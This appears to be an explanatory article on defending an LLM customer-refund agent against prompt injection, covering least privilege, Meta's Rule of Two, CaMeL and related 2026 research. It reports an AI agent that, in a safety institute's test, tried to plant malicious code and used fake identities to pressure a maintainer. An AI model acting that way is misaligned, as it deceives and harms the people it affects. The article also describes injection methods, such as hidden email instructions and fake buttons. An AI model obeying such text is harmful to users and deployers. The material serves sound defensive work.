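David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary programs but perhaps never in a language model, so David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

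The usual way to reduce the damage is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The refund agent needs to read a customer's emails, look up that customer's order and request a refund, but not to delete emails, change addresses or open other people's orders.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. In one of its scenarios, which could happen to the shop, a company gives its customer-support agent wide permissions at start-up and never checks them again. An attacker who compromises an outside scheduling component uses those old permissions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request separately would have made this much harder.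 OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

Fixed limits on transactions work even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Suppose the shop's payment code refunds only the card used for the purchase, never more than the purchase price, and no more than £500 a day in total. The shop then can't lose more than £500 a day in refunds. The daily total matters because an attacker could otherwise request many small refunds. A similar rule for data would let the agent send replies only to the email address on the order, so that nobody could get it to send order records elsewhere. Neither rule stops a customer from getting a refund by lying about damage to a kettle they really bought.

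Limits like these are also easy to test, and the programmer who writes the test doesn't need to know anything about jailbreaks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces an agent's permissions with a small operating-system kernel and includes a test in which a script plays an attacker in full control of the agent. The shop could do the same by temporarily replacing the model with a script that requests a £10,000 refund, a refund to a new card and another customer's records.

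Refused requests can also help a deployer detect an attack. David C expects that attackers will usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot agents that need more protection. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties:

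- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an email assistant that can read messages from anyone, access private data, and send email without approval. A spam message could make it collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. Its developers could prevent this by letting it read email only from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by having a person approve emails to new recipients.

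The refund agent has all three properties too. It needs both customers' emails and the order records, so the shop has to restrict what the agent can do. Meta accepts human approval "or another reliable means of validation", and the refund limits above arguably qualify for small sums. Staff could approve larger refunds.

The rule is crude because it counts properties without weighing them. An agent with no private data could still send spam from the shop's address if it reads outsiders' emails and can send its own. Meta lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Meta also hopes that "oversight agents" will eventually handle some approvals, but they may make the same mistakes as the agent they supervise.

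Human approval has a similar weakness if the approver sees only the agent's summary, because a summary that misdescribes the email will mislead the approver too. The approval screen should show the order record and the original email. Approvers may also face pressure. The AI Security Institute described a case from its own testing in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. This is a single case, but a filter that checked only the code could not have detected the fake identities.

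### How CaMeL stops an email from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

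1. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with one line to fetch the email, one to extract the address and one to send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
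4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call after checking its arguments and their tags. The policy might allow the reminder if the address belongs to a known contact and otherwise ask the user.

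Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives the email, so its program has no step that forwards anything. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without noticing this flaw, which CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to fix.

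CaMeL trusts the person making the request, but in the shop's case that person is a customer and may be the scammer. Since nearly every refund follows the same steps, the shop could write the program itself and treat everything the customer writes as untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, gives similar advice. It recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks (Willison, 2025). That restriction would ruin a general assistant but hardly affects an agent that only handles refunds.

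### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without it. AgentDojo gives an agent office and banking tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent's tools return.

Other teams have found a much larger loss of completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, the system the paper introduces, completed 59. The comparison may understate CaMeL's performance, because the team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test and was promoting a competing system. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that CaMeL's policies blocked every attack and caused task completion to collapse. With the policies off, many injections succeeded, including 138 of 141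 in one category of tests on one model. A policy that refuses to pay any account number found in an email will block real invoices as well as fake ones.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. It left the policies off, so its results measure only the separation between planning and reading.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
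|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, but the attacks were a fixed set, so these figures alone don't justify leaving CaMeL out to complete more tasks. An attacker who adapts might word an email that gets past GPT-5.5's training, but the wording wouldn't influence CaMeL's planner, because the planner never reads the email.

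Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to finish its plan before the agent reads any data. If a customer's email concerns two orders, for example, an ordinary agent can look up the second one after reading the email, but a CaMeL agent can look it up only if its program already includes that step.

### Gaps that researchers found in 2026

Agents that are each secure on their own can be insecure when combined. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads emails and another that issues refunds. The first agent safely treats an email as data, but then includes part of it in a message to the second, which treats the message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their test. They fixed it by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the second agent's planner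 can't read. After that, no attack succeeded, but the change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans have to cover cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises, so they averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step but could use a fake button to send the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues added a second, independent vision model to check the first, but an attacker could get around this too. The same kind of attack on the shop needs no technical skill. If the plan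 is to pay when the photo shows a broken kettle, a scammer can send a photo of somebody else's broken kettle.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. The shop could require an order check on every path that leads to a refund. If a plan breaks this rule, the checker identifies the faulty path and the privileged model tries again. This catches the mistake before the task starts, but the checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

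### Why harmful text still needs filters

When a user asks for help making a weapon, the answer itself is the harm, so a rule has no recipient or amount to check. CaMeL doesn't help because it trusts the user, who in a jailbreak is the attacker. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's replies or help given to attackers. An injected email could therefore make the agent tell a customer that the kettle is safe to use, even if it moved none of the shop's money.

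The shop could avoid some of this by sending fixed templates for messages like refund confirmations, but a help desk that used only templates would have little need for a language model. For everything else, the shop needs refusal training and filters, which will miss some things. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that inaccurate medical or financial advice can look completely normal to a filter. They work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI risk management, but their point is sound.

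### Choosing a filter by the misses it shares

A shop that wants a second filter should test it on the attacks that the provider's safeguard misses. Suppose the shop collects 500 test attacks and the provider's safeguard misses 50 of them. The shop then tries two outside filters on the same attacks:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it misses on its own | 40 | 200 |
| Attacks that get past both it and the provider | 30 | 10 |
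| The same figure if the two erred independently | 4 | 20 |

Although B is a much weaker filter than A on its own, it is a much better addition to the provider's safeguards. Only 2% of attacks get past both the provider's layer and B, compared with 6% for the provider's layer and A. A is good at catching attacks that the provider already catches, which adds little protection for this shop.

The shop could get the second row by running each filter on just the 50 attacks that the provider missed. It would still need harmless requests to compare false refusals, because B would be a poor choice if it also blocked a tenth of honest customers. The shop also needs to start with enough attacks. If it started with 50 instead of 500, the provider would miss about five, and the difference between three shared misses and one could easily be luck.

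B's weakness does matter if the provider's safeguard stops working. With only the outside filter running, A would let through 8% of attacks and B 40%. B is still the better choice unless more than one attack in nine arrives during such an outage. An attacker who can tell when the safeguard is down might well time enough attacks to exceed that share, so the shop should probably stop issuing automatic refunds during an outage.

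Before it relies on the 2%, the shop should also let testers attack the provider's safeguard and the new filter together.

### Three additions to the refund agent

The table shows how three possible additions differ from the provider's classifier. In the middle column, the shop runs CaMeL's interpreter but still rents the models from the provider.

| | Outside filter on a rival's model | CaMeL-style design | Refund limits and staff approval |
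|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly different | Different | Different |
| Underlying model | Different | Interpreter uses none, but the provider's model reads the email | None |
| Training data | May overlap | Interpreter uses none | None |
| Operator | Different | Shop runs the interpreter, provider runs the models | Different |
| Information | Usually the same text | Also the source of each value | Also the order records |

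The shop should start with the refund limits, which differ from the classifier in every row and are probably the cheapest of the three. Yang's tests of rules and LLM judges also support adding a layer with a different mechanism. The outside filter differs least from the classifier, but it is the only one of the three that does much against harmful text.

The shop runs both the interpreter and the refund limits, so those two layers are less independent of each other than they are of the provider. Someone who stole the right shop password could switch off both. An error in the order records could cause the refund limits and the staff member to fail at the same time.

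### Delay, upkeep and who sees the data

A refund limit adds a database lookup, which customers won't notice. CaMeL takes longer, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters. Human approval can take hours. If the shop gets 300 refund requests a month and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 15 hours a month, while reviewing only the largest tenth takes an hour and a half. Reviewing fewer requests is also safer in one respect, because people who have to review everything tend to approve requests without reading them.

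Every extra filter adds false refusals, and fixed limits cause some too. For example, a customer whose card has expired has a good reason to ask for a refund to a new one, so the shop should send such requests to staff instead of refusing them.

Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. Willison worries that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain their own policies, and admits to having trouble with security policies after two decades in the field. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that outdated permission lists can give agents more access than intended. Some policies, such as "be generous to loyal customers", are hard to write as rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies translating plain language into rules as a fundamental difficulty.

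An outside filter also lets another company see customers' emails, whereas CaMeL can reduce the number of parties that see private data. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model may be good enough, and the shop could run it on its own computers. The privileged model's supplier would then never receive the emails.

### What official guidance asks for

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The NCSC also recommended sandboxing, or running an agent in a closed-off environment. This supports adding a layer outside the model, but that layer could still come from the model's provider, since providers can sell sandboxes too.

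The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends defense in depth. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a consensus in favor of "combining multiple independent mechanisms" to protect an agent's tools. Neither recommendation is legally binding.

David C's advice follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI, but it doesn't tell deployers to make their layers independent. Burt and colleagues warn that companies relying only on filters expose themselves to significant liability, but they cite no law that requires independent layers. Nuclear designers work to a standard that does require independence, as far as is practicable.

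A shop could easily meet a legal duty to have "several layers" without becoming safer, by buying two filters built on the same base model. A duty to test the layers on the same attacks and record how many get past every layer would be harder to meet without improving safety. It would also favor filter B over filter A, which a rule based on each filter's own miss rate would not.
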